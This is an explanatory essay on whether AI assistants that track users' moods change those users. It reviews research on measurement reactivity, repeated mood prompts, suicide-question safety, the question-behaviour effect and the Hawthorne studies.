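# When an AI system tracks a user's state, does the tracking change the user?

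## Five ways tracking can act on a person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT increasingly track how their users are doing. An assistant may ask directly or infer a user's mood from the wording of a message, save it for later conversations, and adjust its answers. Psychologists and medical researchers have long known that measuring people can change them. An assistant has more ways of changing someone than a questionnaire does, because it keeps talking to the person and bases what it says on the measurement.

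In an ordinary case, a woman writes to an assistant late at night about a quarrel with her sister. The system marks her as distressed, replies more gently and with less advice than it otherwise would, and stores a line about the quarrel. When she comes back the next afternoon for help with a spreadsheet, the assistant first asks how she is feeling. "Better, thanks," she types. Her answer does not support a supporter's claim that the product made her feel better, or a critic's claim that it reminded her of a quarrel she had already put aside.

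Products with these parts already exist. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different kind of model that applies the company's safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Popa's *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (2026) describes a system built at the University of Ottawa that takes in heart rate and tone of voice as well as text and offers support before anyone asks.

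Tracking may leave a person worse off or misled, but failing to notice distress may also do harm. OpenAI defends its notes on the grounds that a request which looks harmless alone can mean something quite different after signs of distress in an earlier chat. American legislators have acted on both concerns. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists crisis-intervention protocols among the laws' shared themes. Such a protocol is of little use if the system cannot recognize a crisis. New York, one of the twelve, adopted a further law in October 2026 restricting companion features for under-18s. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists flattery among the restricted features, along with the use of something a child confided the day before. If the woman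 had been fifteen, the friendly question about her feelings might have come close to what that law restricts.

### The five routes

Asking affects a person through the steps they take to answer. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) describes how people read the question, think about what it means, monitor what they are feeling or doing, and pick a response. The woman with the spreadsheet may not have been thinking about her sister, but she has to check in order to answer. According to the paper, a person who is good at repairing a bad mood may then catch it early and do something about it, while a person who is bad at this may start to brood.

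Watching affects the user through her belief that the system is tracking her, even if it never asks her anything. She might write more cheerfully to stop the assistant fussing, or exaggerate how bad she feels so that it takes her seriously. This resembles what psychologists call the Hawthorne effect, which *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* defines as participants altering their behaviour because researchers are paying attention to them. Because belief is enough, a company could in principle change her behaviour by announcing a tracking feature and never switching it on.

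The system can tell the user its estimate, for example by saying "you seem distressed". The user then has an outside judgment of her state, which she can accept or resist. In practice, telling is hard to separate from asking, because a question like "are you still upset about your sister?" also reveals the estimate.

Adapting means that the reply changes with the estimate. If the system would have answered her differently had it marked her as mildly annoyed, the answer was a state-conditioned reply. Such a reply can affect her without her noticing. The gentle tone may calm her, or it may leave her surer than she ought to be that the sister was in the wrong. Her next message will reflect that effect, and the system will read that message too. This starts a feedback loop in which her state shapes the reply and the reply shapes her next state.

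Training can affect a person through other users' reactions. A user might press a thumbs-up button or simply come back the next day. If the company uses reactions like these from a great many people to adjust the model, the model will treat the next person with a quarrel a little differently, though that person may never have reacted to anything. This can happen without an explicit estimate of anyone's mood.

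Of the five, only watching requires the user to already know, or at least believe, that she is being tracked. Telling gives her that knowledge. Asking requires her to notice a question, but she need not know that anyone keeps the answer. "How are you feeling?" prompts her to examine her feelings even if the system discards her reply. Adapting and training require nothing from her. If a company conceals its tracking, watching and telling can't affect her, but adapting still can, and she can't allow for it.

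Medical researchers have already encountered most of these effects. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) advises people who design medical trials to consider possible bias from the measurement itself (asking), participants' knowledge or anticipation of it (watching), and disclosure of the results (telling). It also describes something close to adapting, since regular readings may lead doctors and nurses to give a patient more attention or extra tests. But clinic staff adapt from one appointment to the next, while an assistant can adapt in its next message. The paper lists nothing comparable to training.

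### State, estimate and reaction

A *user state* is the mood, stress, needs, intentions or beliefs that a system tries to track in a person at a given time. The system's *estimate* of that state may be a word such as "distressed", an entry in a profile, or a pattern in the model's internal activations that researchers can detect with a linear probe, a simple trained formula.

A system's estimate of a user's state can easily differ from the user's actual state. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines the memory logs that assistants assemble from months of passing remarks, and describes their contents as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The woman may have been furious and enjoying it. Telling and adapting would then affect her through a wrong estimate, and there is no reason to think that a wrong estimate affects a person less than a right one.

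*Measurement reactivity* is any change in a person, or in the person's answers, that measuring causes. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* (Miles, Elbourne and colleagues, 2018) notes that the change may be in behaviour, emotion or belief. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, 2026) separates a *real change*, in the feeling or behaviour itself, from a *reporting change*, in which people answer differalthough what they are reporting on has not changed. If the assistant's question made the woman notice that she had got over the quarrel, and her mood lifted, that was a real change. It was only a reporting change if she felt as bad as before and typed "better, thanks" because she wanted her spreadsheet.

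Reporting can also shift without any such motive. Stone describes recalibration, where an extreme experience stretches a person's sense of the scale. After the worst quarrel of her life, she may give a five to the kind of bad day she used to rate seven out of ten. Some people also overstate their symptoms at the start because they want help, and their later scores look like recovery.

Stone points out that most studies cannot tell a real change from a change in reporting, because that requires an objective measurement of what is being reported. A step counter can check what people say about walking, but there is no equivalent for sadness. With an AI assistant, a change in reporting may also lead to a real change, because the system works largely from what people write. The new reports alter the system's estimate of the user's mood, the estimate alters its reply, and the reply may then alter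 the mood itself.

### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a company picks a thousand users who seem distressed, has its assistant ask about their mood every day, and finds that they feel better a month later. The improvement wouldn't show that asking helped, and the reasons have little to do with AI.

Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, set out why patients' scores may fall before treatment has even begun. Symptoms wax and wane, and people tend to seek help when theirs are worse than usual, so they are more likely to improve from there than to get worse. People who seek help may also do other sensible things around the same time, like turning to friends or taking sick leave. To see what the waxing and waning could do alone, Huhn and colleagues simulated patients who each drift around a personal long-run level, or set-point. On average,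 a patient's distance from that level shrinks each day to a fixed fraction *r* of what it was the day before, so that after *d* days

average distance = starting distance × *r*^*d*

Suppose people get in touch when they are one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above their own normal. With *r* at 0.98, a value taken from earlier data, they will on average be 0.87 standard deviations above normal a week later and 0.56 after 29 days, even if nobody does anything for them.

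Measurement error adds to this. Some people fill in a questionnaire on a day when they happen to score high, and a study that admits only high scorers will include them. Their scores tend to drop the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For a long time, this made it hard to tell why control groups in trials of brief advice on drinking report cutting down by about 20%. Researchers suspected that the questions themselves were responsible. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, examined 967 students in New Zealand who had filled in a standard questionnaire on hazardous drinking twice, six months apart, outside any treatment trial. The average score rose by about one point across all the students, but fell by 1.15 points among those who had started at 16 or above and by 1.99 among those who had started at 20 or above.

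Every one of these students had answered much the same questions at the same two times. An analyst who held only the heavy drinkers' scores could have announced that asking students about alcohol makes them drink less. (McCambridge and colleagues note that their reading assumes nothing else acted differently on heavy and light drinkers over the year, which is not certain.)

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin flip decides which of the thousand users the assistant asks, the two groups should be large enough to have about the same share of people at a low point, people whose quarrels were about to end, and people who had exaggerated. If the groups then differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the asking caused the difference. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, gives the principal reason for having a randomised control group: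 people seek care when they are at their worst, and many would have improved without it.

The comparison is harder for mood because researchers mostly find out how people feel by asking them, so even the control group has to answer at least once, at the end. Researchers can instead vary the number of prompts. Ottenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 313 students to either three or nine prompts a day for a week, reasoning that if answering questions changes people, more questions should change them more. The design is sound, but finding no difference between the groups wouldn't rule out that three prompts a day had already had the full effect.

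A control group also shows only the effect of what the researchers varied. If a company gives half its users an assistant with memory and the other half one without, the groups may differ simultaneously in what the assistant asks, what users believe it knows and how it replies. To isolate the effect of telling users their estimated mood, a study would estimate everyone's mood and show the estimate to only half of them. To isolate the effect of adapting replies, it would instead let the estimate shape the replies for only half. Randomising also doesn't make self-reports objective. Two randomised groups can report different moods because one feels better, or because practice has changed how its members use the scale.

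### How large a difference is

Studies of mood use dozens of questionnaires with different scales, so a gap of two points means nothing until one knows the scale. The usual remedy is the *standardised mean difference*. Cochrane, the organisation whose handbook guides much of the reviewing of medical evidence, describes it as the size of an effect relative to how much participants' scores vary within the study. In a formula:

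standardised mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose users whom the assistant asked about their mood finish with an average of 62 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, the other users average 60, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. The difference is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. As a rule of thumb, the statistician Jacob Cohen classed 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. At 0.2, the groups overlap almost entirely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the asked group would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

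*Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* (Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan, 2024) reports the objection to this rule of thumb that a finding's importance depends on its context, and recommends translating results back into points on a familiar questionnaire. The standardized difference can also mislead because it depends on how much users' scores vary. If the same two-point gap had appeared in a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 20, the standardized difference would have been 0.1, even though asking had changed people's scores by the same amount.

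Small differences also take many people to detect. Ottenstein and colleagues calculated that they needed 278 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, and by the same arithmetic a difference of 0.2 takes more than twice as many. Even with enough people, the result is an average, so a result of zero could mean either that the question about the sister affected nobody or that it cheered people who are good at improving their mood about as much as it saddened those who brood.

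## Does being asked about mood change mood?

A mood question takes a few seconds to answer, but there are plausible reasons to expect it to make people feel better, and at least one to expect it to make some of them feel worse.

Putting a feeling into words may weaken it, an effect psychologists call *affect labelling*. Awareness may also help people act. Someone who has rated her mood for a month may notice that it sinks every Sunday evening and start arranging her Sundays differently. But being asked about mood might also lead people to brood. Ottenstein and colleagues expected the questions to help people who are good at repairing a bad mood and to harm people who are not. They based this on an earlier finding by Lischetzke and Eid that, among people who managed their moods well, those who habitually attended to their feelings tended to be happier, while among people who managed them badly,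 the attentive ones tended to be less happy. That finding is a correlation between long-standing habits, and it may not apply to answering a question on a phone.

### Naming a feeling

Much of the laboratory evidence on labelling is encouraging. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022), in *Affect labeling*, showed 63 people unpleasant pictures and had them choose which of two labels better described what they felt. Some chose while looking at the picture, some straight afterwards and some ten seconds later. Labelling lowered distress, and the timing made no difference.

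The main finding against labelling an emotion concerns people who are also trying to manage it. In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) found that naming an emotion interfered with both reappraisal (rethinking what the upsetting thing means) and mindful acceptance (letting the feeling be without fighting it). If that holds outside the laboratory, an assistant that asks a user to name her anger at her sister and then offers a kinder reading of the sister's behaviour may be weakening its own advice.

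The effect of naming an emotion may also depend on the person. *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy* describes an experiment in which people listened to upsetting recordings. Participants with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense and unstable emotions, felt less distress if they labelled the emotion before using reappraisal or mindfulness. Labelling made no difference for healthy participants.

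In these experiments, researchers upset people first and then observe them for the next few moments. A mood prompt, by contrast, may reach someone who feels fine while waiting in a supermarket queue, and the person usually answers with a number. Researchers therefore have to test the effects of repeated mood questions directly.

### Ten prompts a day for a week

De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, ran what they believed was the first experiment designed to test whether reporting emotions changes them. They randomly assigned 90 students to three groups of 30. For seven days, a phone prompted each student ten times a day to rate ten states on sliders from 0 to 100. One group rated only positive feelings, such as cheerful and hopeful, and another rated only negative ones, such as sad and irritated. The control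 group rated states chosen to involve as little emotion as possible, including thirst, itchiness and the urge to urinate. On average, students answered 92% of the prompts. The researchers told them only that the study was about how emotions move through the day, so that nobody would try to produce a change.

They expected positive feelings to rise in the group that reported them and negative feelings to fall in the other. Neither happened. Positive feelings started at about 65 and changed by 0.007 points per unit of time, and negative feelings started at about 13 and changed by 0.005. If the unit is one prompt, as the notation suggests, that comes to half a point or less over the whole week, and neither slope differed reliably from zero. (Negative feelings had little room to fall, given where they started.)

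The flat slopes are evidence against a gradual drift, but they don't rule out an effect that starts with the first question and stays constant. If every prompt raised mood by the same three points, the line would also be flat. Nobody tracked cheerfulness in students who weren't rating it, so the comparison between groups is between trends in cheerfulness and trends in thirst and itching.

The only outcome measured in all three groups was the score on a standard nine-item depression questionnaire, which the students filled in before the week, after it and a month later. Scores fell during the week across the groups and were back at their starting level a month later, with no reliable difference between the groups. Because the control group's scores followed much the same course as those of the two emotion groups, reporting emotions is unlikely to have caused the temporary drop.

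De Vuyst and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared fall. Bodily states have an emotional side (hungry people get irritable), so the control students may have been reporting emotions too. Or taking part in a study may have lowered the scores, whatever the questions were. People also tend to give higher scores the first time they fill in such a questionnaire, which would produce the same fall. Every student received prompts, so there was no group that only filled in the questionnaire, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It therefore gives some evidence that asking about emotions has much the same effect as asking about itches, but it can't show that either has no effect. The groups were also small. A simple comparison of two groups of 30 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.7 standard deviations, which is close to what Cohen called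 large.

### Asking more often

Earlier work had suggested that the effect depends on the person. In *Effects of intensive mobile happiness reporting in daily life*, Conner and Reid (2012) had people report their happiness at different frequencies for two weeks. According to Ottenstein and colleagues' summary, people low in depression or neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) grew happier with frequent prompts, while people high in either grew happier with few. A company might conclude that it should question happy users often and unhappy users rarely.

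Later studies give that advice little support. De Vuyst and colleagues found that mood did not change differently over the week for students with high and low depression scores. Ottenstein and colleagues sent 313 students either three or nine prompts a day and found no average trend in mood. Skill at repairing a bad mood, which was expected to determine who would brood, did not predict whose mood rose or fell. The original pattern could still be real, because neither study repeated Conner and Reid's exactly. Both covered only a week, and De Vuyst's team did not vary the number of prompts.

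Ottenstein and colleagues also estimated that mood drifted upwards in 53% of the students and downwards in 47%. A week of ordinary life would probably produce a similar split, though the prompts could have helped about half of the students and hurt the rest.

Emotional clarity did rise, meaning how easy the students found it to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. It went up by 0.05 points a day on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 over the week, with no reliable difference between three prompts and nine. The students may have got better at telling their feelings apart, or the same four mood questions may just have become easier to answer with repetition.

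In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 2023), 151 students received three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, each with 30 or 60 questions, and their positive feelings did decline. It is hard to be confident that the prompts caused this, because the study again had no unprompted group. If questioning were the cause, more frequent or longer questionnaires should have led to a larger decline, but neither number nor length had a consistent effect on the changes.

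In the same study, students' daily ratings of their emotional awareness fell, but in interviews with 50 of them afterwards, they said it had grown. Both reports could be honest, because a student who starts paying attention may discover how much she had been missing and rate herself lower, which is the recalibration Stone describes. Alternatively, students may have been answering without much thought by the second week. Their answers did become faster and less varied.

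### Grief, with an unprompted group

*Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (Franzen and Lenferink, 2025) included the comparison that the student experiments lacked. The researchers recruited 184 adults in the Netherlands who had lost someone three to six months earlier. Half received five prompts a day for two weeks, while the other half waited. The prompts asked about experiences such as yearning, numbness, and feeling that life was meaningless without the person. These questions seem more likely than most mood questions to make people feel worse.

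On a scale from 10 to 50, grief scores fell from 29.7 to 26.8 in the prompted group and from 29.7 to 27.4 in the waiting group. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference between the groups was less than a point, well within chance. The groups did not differ reliably in depression or post-traumatic stress either. An earlier study had used the same schedule without a control group and found that grief eased over the two weeks. Grief also eased in Franzen and Lenferink's waiting group, which suggests that it would have eased in the earlier study without the prompts.

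The waiting group still answered questions about grief in two telephone interviews, so the trial compared answering a few questions with answering many. The researchers planned for enough people to detect a moderate effect and could have missed a small one. They also report that people with worse grief at the start were more likely to improve, and suggest that monitoring may benefit such people. This is weak support for a benefit, because the analysis pooled everyone after they had all gone through the prompts, and high scorers tend to score lower on a second measurement whatever happens in between.

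### Months of mood monitoring

Two weeks may be too short, and the best summary for longer periods is *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026). It reviews randomised trials in which people with depression or bipolar disorder recorded their mood at least weekly for three months or more. It covers eight trials with 1,230 participants and pools symptom scores from seven of them. In the table, a negative number means fewer symptoms in the monitoring group.

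| Outcome | Comparisons (people) | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania, bipolar disorder | 6 (873) | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, bipolar disorder | 6 (873) | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression, at 6 months | 2 (268) | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression, at 12 months | 2 (262) | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

Readers who check these figures against the paper's abstract will find two discrepancies. The abstract gives the mania result as 0.16 without the minus sign, which can't be right, because 0.16 lies outside its own interval. For bipolar depression, the paper prints a p-value of .02, which would normally mean a statistically significant effect, but the interval extends well to either side of zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about .5. The .02 fits a different test, of whether the trials differ from one another by more than chance, and they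 do seem to. The average effect on bipolar depression is therefore not significant, and the results vary a good deal between trials.

The estimates all lean slightly towards benefit, but the last is only borderline significant and rests on just two trials. A larger problem is that none of the trials tested monitoring alone. In several, a nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse. Others added coaching, exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, or guidance on managing symptoms. The nurse could therefore have produced a small benefit or hidden a small harm from the monitoring. In the two earliest trials of one Danish system, which included nurse contact, the results for depression leaned towards harm, though not significantly.

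None of the trials used momentary assessment, which prompts people several times a day. The meta-analysis covers people who keep a mood record for months, usually with some help, so it provides little evidence about an assistant that asks users how they feel every time they open it.

A trial called MoodMonitor would have come closer to testing the effect of asking alone. In *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) planned to recruit 160 people with mild to moderate depressive symptoms and follow them for 12 weeks. One group would rate its mood, usually once a day, another would rate how energetic it felt, and the rest would only fill in a depression questionnaire at the start, middle and end. The trial involved no nurse or therapy, but participants could look at a graph of their own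 ratings, so some of any effect could have come from being shown their ratings rather than being asked for them. Data collection was due to end in November 2016, but no results seem to have been published. If the trial found no effect, as many small trials do, its absence makes the published record slightly overstate how often asking changes mood.

### What patients say

*Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues, 2026) brings together seven reviews covering 111 studies and 19,945 people. In interviews, many participants described clearer effects than the trials found. Many said that monitoring worked for them, and they used their records to adjust their sleep, talk to people they trusted or judge when to call a professional. Others found it a burden or an unwelcome reminder of being ill. In the review of adverse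 events, about 2% of people reported that their mood got worse and 4% reported burden or stress. Another 5% reported self-harm, but they were already at risk and there is no evidence that monitoring caused it.

These percentages are probably rough. Only one of the three depression trials in the meta-analysis reported adverse effects. In that trial, three participants found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful. People who quit because the questions upset them may also never say so.

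The researchers suggest that the benefits may be real but indirect. Someone might understand her illness better and feel more in control of it without any change in her symptom score. They also acknowledge that people may feel helped because they expect to be. A simpler problem with both the praise and the complaints is that nobody knows how a user would have felt without the questions. Someone whose depression lifts a month after she downloads an app will naturally credit the app, though she might have improved without it.

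### Questions about suicidal thoughts

The stakes are highest when the questions are about suicide. Most evidence suggests that taking part in suicide research does not harm patients, although 65% of medical ethics committee members in a 2009 survey thought it would. A 2018 review of 13 studies found no significant harm from asking, but people in those studies did not face the same questions up to a hundred times in a few weeks. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies of momentary assessment and found no sign that repeated questions systematically worsened mood or suicidal thinking.

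Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, then looked for people whom the averages might have missed. They asked 82 adults with current suicidal thoughts to rate their mood and suicidal thinking four times a day for three weeks. On average, these ratings showed no trend, and scores on a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts were slightly lower after the three weeks than before. Yet of the 58 people who gave feedback afterwards, 22% said that the questions had worsened their mood, 18% that the questions had triggered suicidal thoughts and 10% that the questions had made such thoughts worse. 22% also said that their mood had improved. People who started with more severe symptoms were more likely to report that their suicidal thoughts had got worse.

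The researchers also found no increase when they checked the ratings of people who reported harm. Those people might have misremembered, or each question might have caused a brief dip that had passed by the next prompt. The result might also mean very little, because the groups contained only 13, 10 and 6 people. Even for the full sample, the printed standard error for suicidal thinking is 0.14 points a day. If that figure is correct, the study can't rule out a change of several points over three weeks on a scale that runs to about ten.

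The study also had no control group, so it can't show what the same people would have experienced without the prompts. Kivelä and colleagues describe two more informative experiments. One compared two weeks of prompts that included questions about suicide with two weeks of prompts about other negative experiences, and found no difference in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. The other varied how often 101 adults with recent suicidal thoughts received prompts, and found no harm from more frequent ones. However, Ottenstein and colleagues list one study of teenagers in which suicidality increased.

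Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had answered such questions for about half a year after leaving psychiatric hospital. Some said that a prompt had occasionally triggered or strengthened suicidal thoughts. Nobody described a prompt leading to a suicidal act, and passages describing no change were far more common than passages describing harm. Several doubted that they could or would answer during an acute crisis. Averages that show no change are therefore less reassuring, because data may be missing from the worst hours. In the three-week study, the share of prompts answered fell from 91% on the first day to 68% on the last.

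### What an average can hide

Being asked about mood probably has little effect on the average person's mood over a week or two. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them prompted every participant and so had no unprompted group for comparison. The bereavement trial did have one, and its results also suggest little effect. The average effect is less certain over longer periods and for people in crisis.

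The average could still combine people whom the questions help with people whom they harm. Comparing the spread of scores partly tests this, because such a mix should make scores more spread out in the prompted group than in the waiting group. In the bereavement trial, the prompted group's scores were not more spread out. The standard deviation for grief was 6.2 in the prompted group and 7.7 in the waiting group, and for depression the two were nearly equal. Marked worsening of grief was also about as rare with prompts (2 of 66 people) as without them (3 of 89), although the prompted count excluded people who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

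This is good evidence against large effects in opposite directions, but it doesn't rule out harm to a few people. Suppose the prompts made one person in twenty worse by five points on the grief scale and did not affect anyone else. The average would move by a quarter of a point, and a standard deviation of 7.3 would grow to about 7.4. No trial of 184 people could detect changes that small, but if a product had a million similar users, 50,000 of them would feel noticeably worse.

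## Does being asked or watched change behaviour?

The assistant could ask the woman whether she expects to phone her sister this week, instead of asking how she feels. Psychologists have studied the effects of asking people what they will do for more than forty years, and the first results were striking.

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman reported experiments in which people predicted how they would respond to a request and later received it. In the best-known one, the request was to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 31% of people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had not. Nearly half of the first group had predicted they would agree, so they overestimated their generosity, but predicting also made them more likely to agree. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported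 a similar effect among American consumers. Asking households whether they intended to buy a car in the next six months raised the share that bought one from about 2.4% to 3.3%.

When asking people about a behaviour changes what they do, the change is now called the *question-behaviour effect*. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average standardised mean difference of 0.24. That counts as a small effect, but it would matter in a vaccination campaign. If half of a group would turn up anyway, it would raise attendance to about 60%.

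### Why later estimates are smaller

Reviews restricted to randomised trials of health behaviour have found much smaller effects. In a 2016 commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta compared Wood and colleagues' results with those of a 2015 review of 33 such trials that they had co-written. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated that review to cover 43 trials and about 104,000 people. In the table, a positive number means that people who answered questions did more of the healthy behaviour.

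| Pooled result | Comparisons | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, health behaviours only | 37 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Earlier review by Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues, trials without preregistration | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

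Part of the gap comes from which studies the reviews included. Wood and colleagues included non-randomised comparisons, in which the people who received questions may have differed from the others to begin with. The two teams also classified behaviours differently. For example, one review counted some blood-donation studies as health behaviour, while the other counted them as helping others. When Rodrigues and colleagues reclassified their own trials the way Wood's team had, their estimate for health behaviour rose from 0.09 to 0.14, still about half of 0.29.

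Another part probably comes from studies that nobody published. Researchers often test the question-behaviour effect as a side issue in larger projects, and can easily leave it out of the paper if they find no effect. Both teams found signs of this publication bias. Preregistration, where researchers publicly record their plans before collecting data, makes it harder to drop or reshape a disappointing result, and the six preregistered trials found no effect on average. The largest sent nearly 40,000 people in Britain a letter about bowel-cancer screening, with or without a questionnaire, and the questionnaire did not raise attendance. The average estimate stays at 0.06 without that trial, so the trial alone doesn't explain why the average is low.

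The preregistered trials covered only screening, health checks, organ donation, drinking and sexual behaviour, so they can't rule out an effect on other behaviour. In the review by Miles and colleagues, the largest statistically significant effects were on flossing (0.50, from two trials with 157 people) and physical activity (0.21, from five trials), and no preregistered trial tested either. Trials with a low risk of bias also showed a slightly larger effect than the rest (0.07 against 0.03), so careless methods probably don't explain the whole effect. The effect is probably close to zero for a typical adult answering a questionnaire about a medical appointment, and may be larger for small daily habits, though the evidence for that is limited.

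### Four explanations, none well supported

Wood and colleagues also tested why questions might change behaviour. One theory is that a question about exercise brings people's opinion of exercise to mind, and they then act on it. If so, the effect should be largest where most people returned the questionnaire and most of them liked the behaviour. Another theory is that a question reminds people that their actions don't match their standards. This causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, and they act to reduce the mismatch. If so, the effect should be larger where independent raters expected people to feel more discomfort.

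The other two theories concern mental rehearsal. Sherman suggested that people who predict an action picture themselves doing it, which later makes the action seem more likely. If so, questions should have more effect when the action is easy to picture. People who dislike fatty food, for example, should be affected more by a question about avoiding it than by one about eating it. The other theory is that people may find a decision easier the second time because they have already gone through it once. In that case, the effect should be strongest when the question closely matches the later behaviour.

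The 116 tests gave little support to any of the four predictions. This is weaker evidence against the theories than it seems, because the reviewers mostly had to rely on ratings of what participants probably thought and felt. More direct experiments have had conflicting results. In one, an exercise known to reduce dissonance weakened the effect. In another, people who care a lot about being consistent were no more susceptible than anyone else.

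Questions did have a larger effect on behaviour that is easy and socially approved, and on students. Phoning a sister is fairly easy and most people would approve of it, so an assistant's question might have more effect there than on a plan to give up drinking. But the question would also remind the user to phone. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that a fair test of questionnaires as a public health tool would compare them with ordinary reminders, and a fair test of an assistant's questions would do the same.

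### Counting steps and meals

A phone or fitness tracker records behaviour all day, unlike a questionnaire, which people usually answer once. König and colleagues (2022) reviewed 31 studies of this kind of continuous measurement, most of them on physical activity. Allmeta (2026) reprints the review as a chapter of *The observer in the Pocket*. The seven experiments with enough data to pool gave a standardised mean difference of 0.27 for physical activity in general and 0.30 for steps alone.

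Several of these experiments deceived their participants. In one, 63 adults first wore a pedometer that the researchers described as a body posture monitor. They then wore it knowing what it was, first with the display sealed, then with the display visible, and finally while also recording their daily steps in a diary. They walked most when they kept the diary. Because the deception had to come first, the researchers couldn't randomise the order, and something else may have changed over the four weeks. The pooled estimate combines 18 comparisons from only seven experiments, and some of those comparisons involve the same people, so its interval (0.16 to 0.39) is probably too narrow.

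The extra walking may not last. In a similar experiment with 90 adults, it had disappeared after a week. Among 45 people with glaucoma whose bottles recorded when they took their medicine, adherence dropped after five or six weeks. Like most of the others in the review, the glaucoma study had no comparison group. Researchers in these studies generally interpreted a gradual decline in healthy behaviour as an initial boost wearing off, but people could also have become tired, busy or ill. One study of people logging their drinks found an effect only among hazardous drinkers. In that group, regression to the mean would also produce a change, as it did among the New Zealand students.

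The longest study of whether being asked about eating changes it found no effect. *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023) followed 132 people for a year. At random moments, a phone asked them whether they were eating, whether they had planned to, and how confident they were of resisting temptation. Participants completed an average of 1,062 of these surveys, most of which took under half a minute. People who completed more surveys did not change more in how far they restrained their eating, how easily they overate or how prone they were to hunger. The number of prompts each person received, which the researchers varied at random, was also unrelated to these changes.

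But everyone in the study was also in a weight-loss programme, with 24 group sessions and daily records of food, exercise and weight. Restraint scores rose from 10.6 to 15.5 out of 21 in the first six months. Someone who already records every meal may learn little more from a prompt about eating. The study also measured the outcome with a questionnaire about eating, so it can't show whether the prompts changed what anyone ate.

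### The Hawthorne studies

A pedometer with a visible display reminds people that someone is recording their steps, but it also shows them how many they have taken. To measure the effect of being watched, researchers have to separate it from the effect of this feedback. The experiments that gave the Hawthorne effect its name did not separate observation from feedback.

The Hawthorne studies, which took place at a Western Electric factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1932, are compatible with an effect of being watched but don't establish one. In the familiar version, which Tech Policy Press' *The risks of the observer effect from being watched by AI* repeats, output rose whatever the researchers did to the lighting, because the workers were responding to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List later recovered the lighting data, which most people had thought lost, and reported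 in 2011 that they showed no such pattern. The researchers had changed the lights on Sundays, and output tended to be higher on Mondays whether or not the lighting had changed. In the factory's other famous experiment, a handful of women assembled telephone relays in a separate room, and their output rose over several years. But the company also changed their pay, breaks and hours and replaced two of them, so nobody can tell how much the observation contributed.

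One experiment in the 2022 review comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing you're being tracked. Researchers gave 78 adolescents the same activity monitor but told only some of them what it recorded. Those who knew were somewhat more active, by 0.38 standard deviations, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

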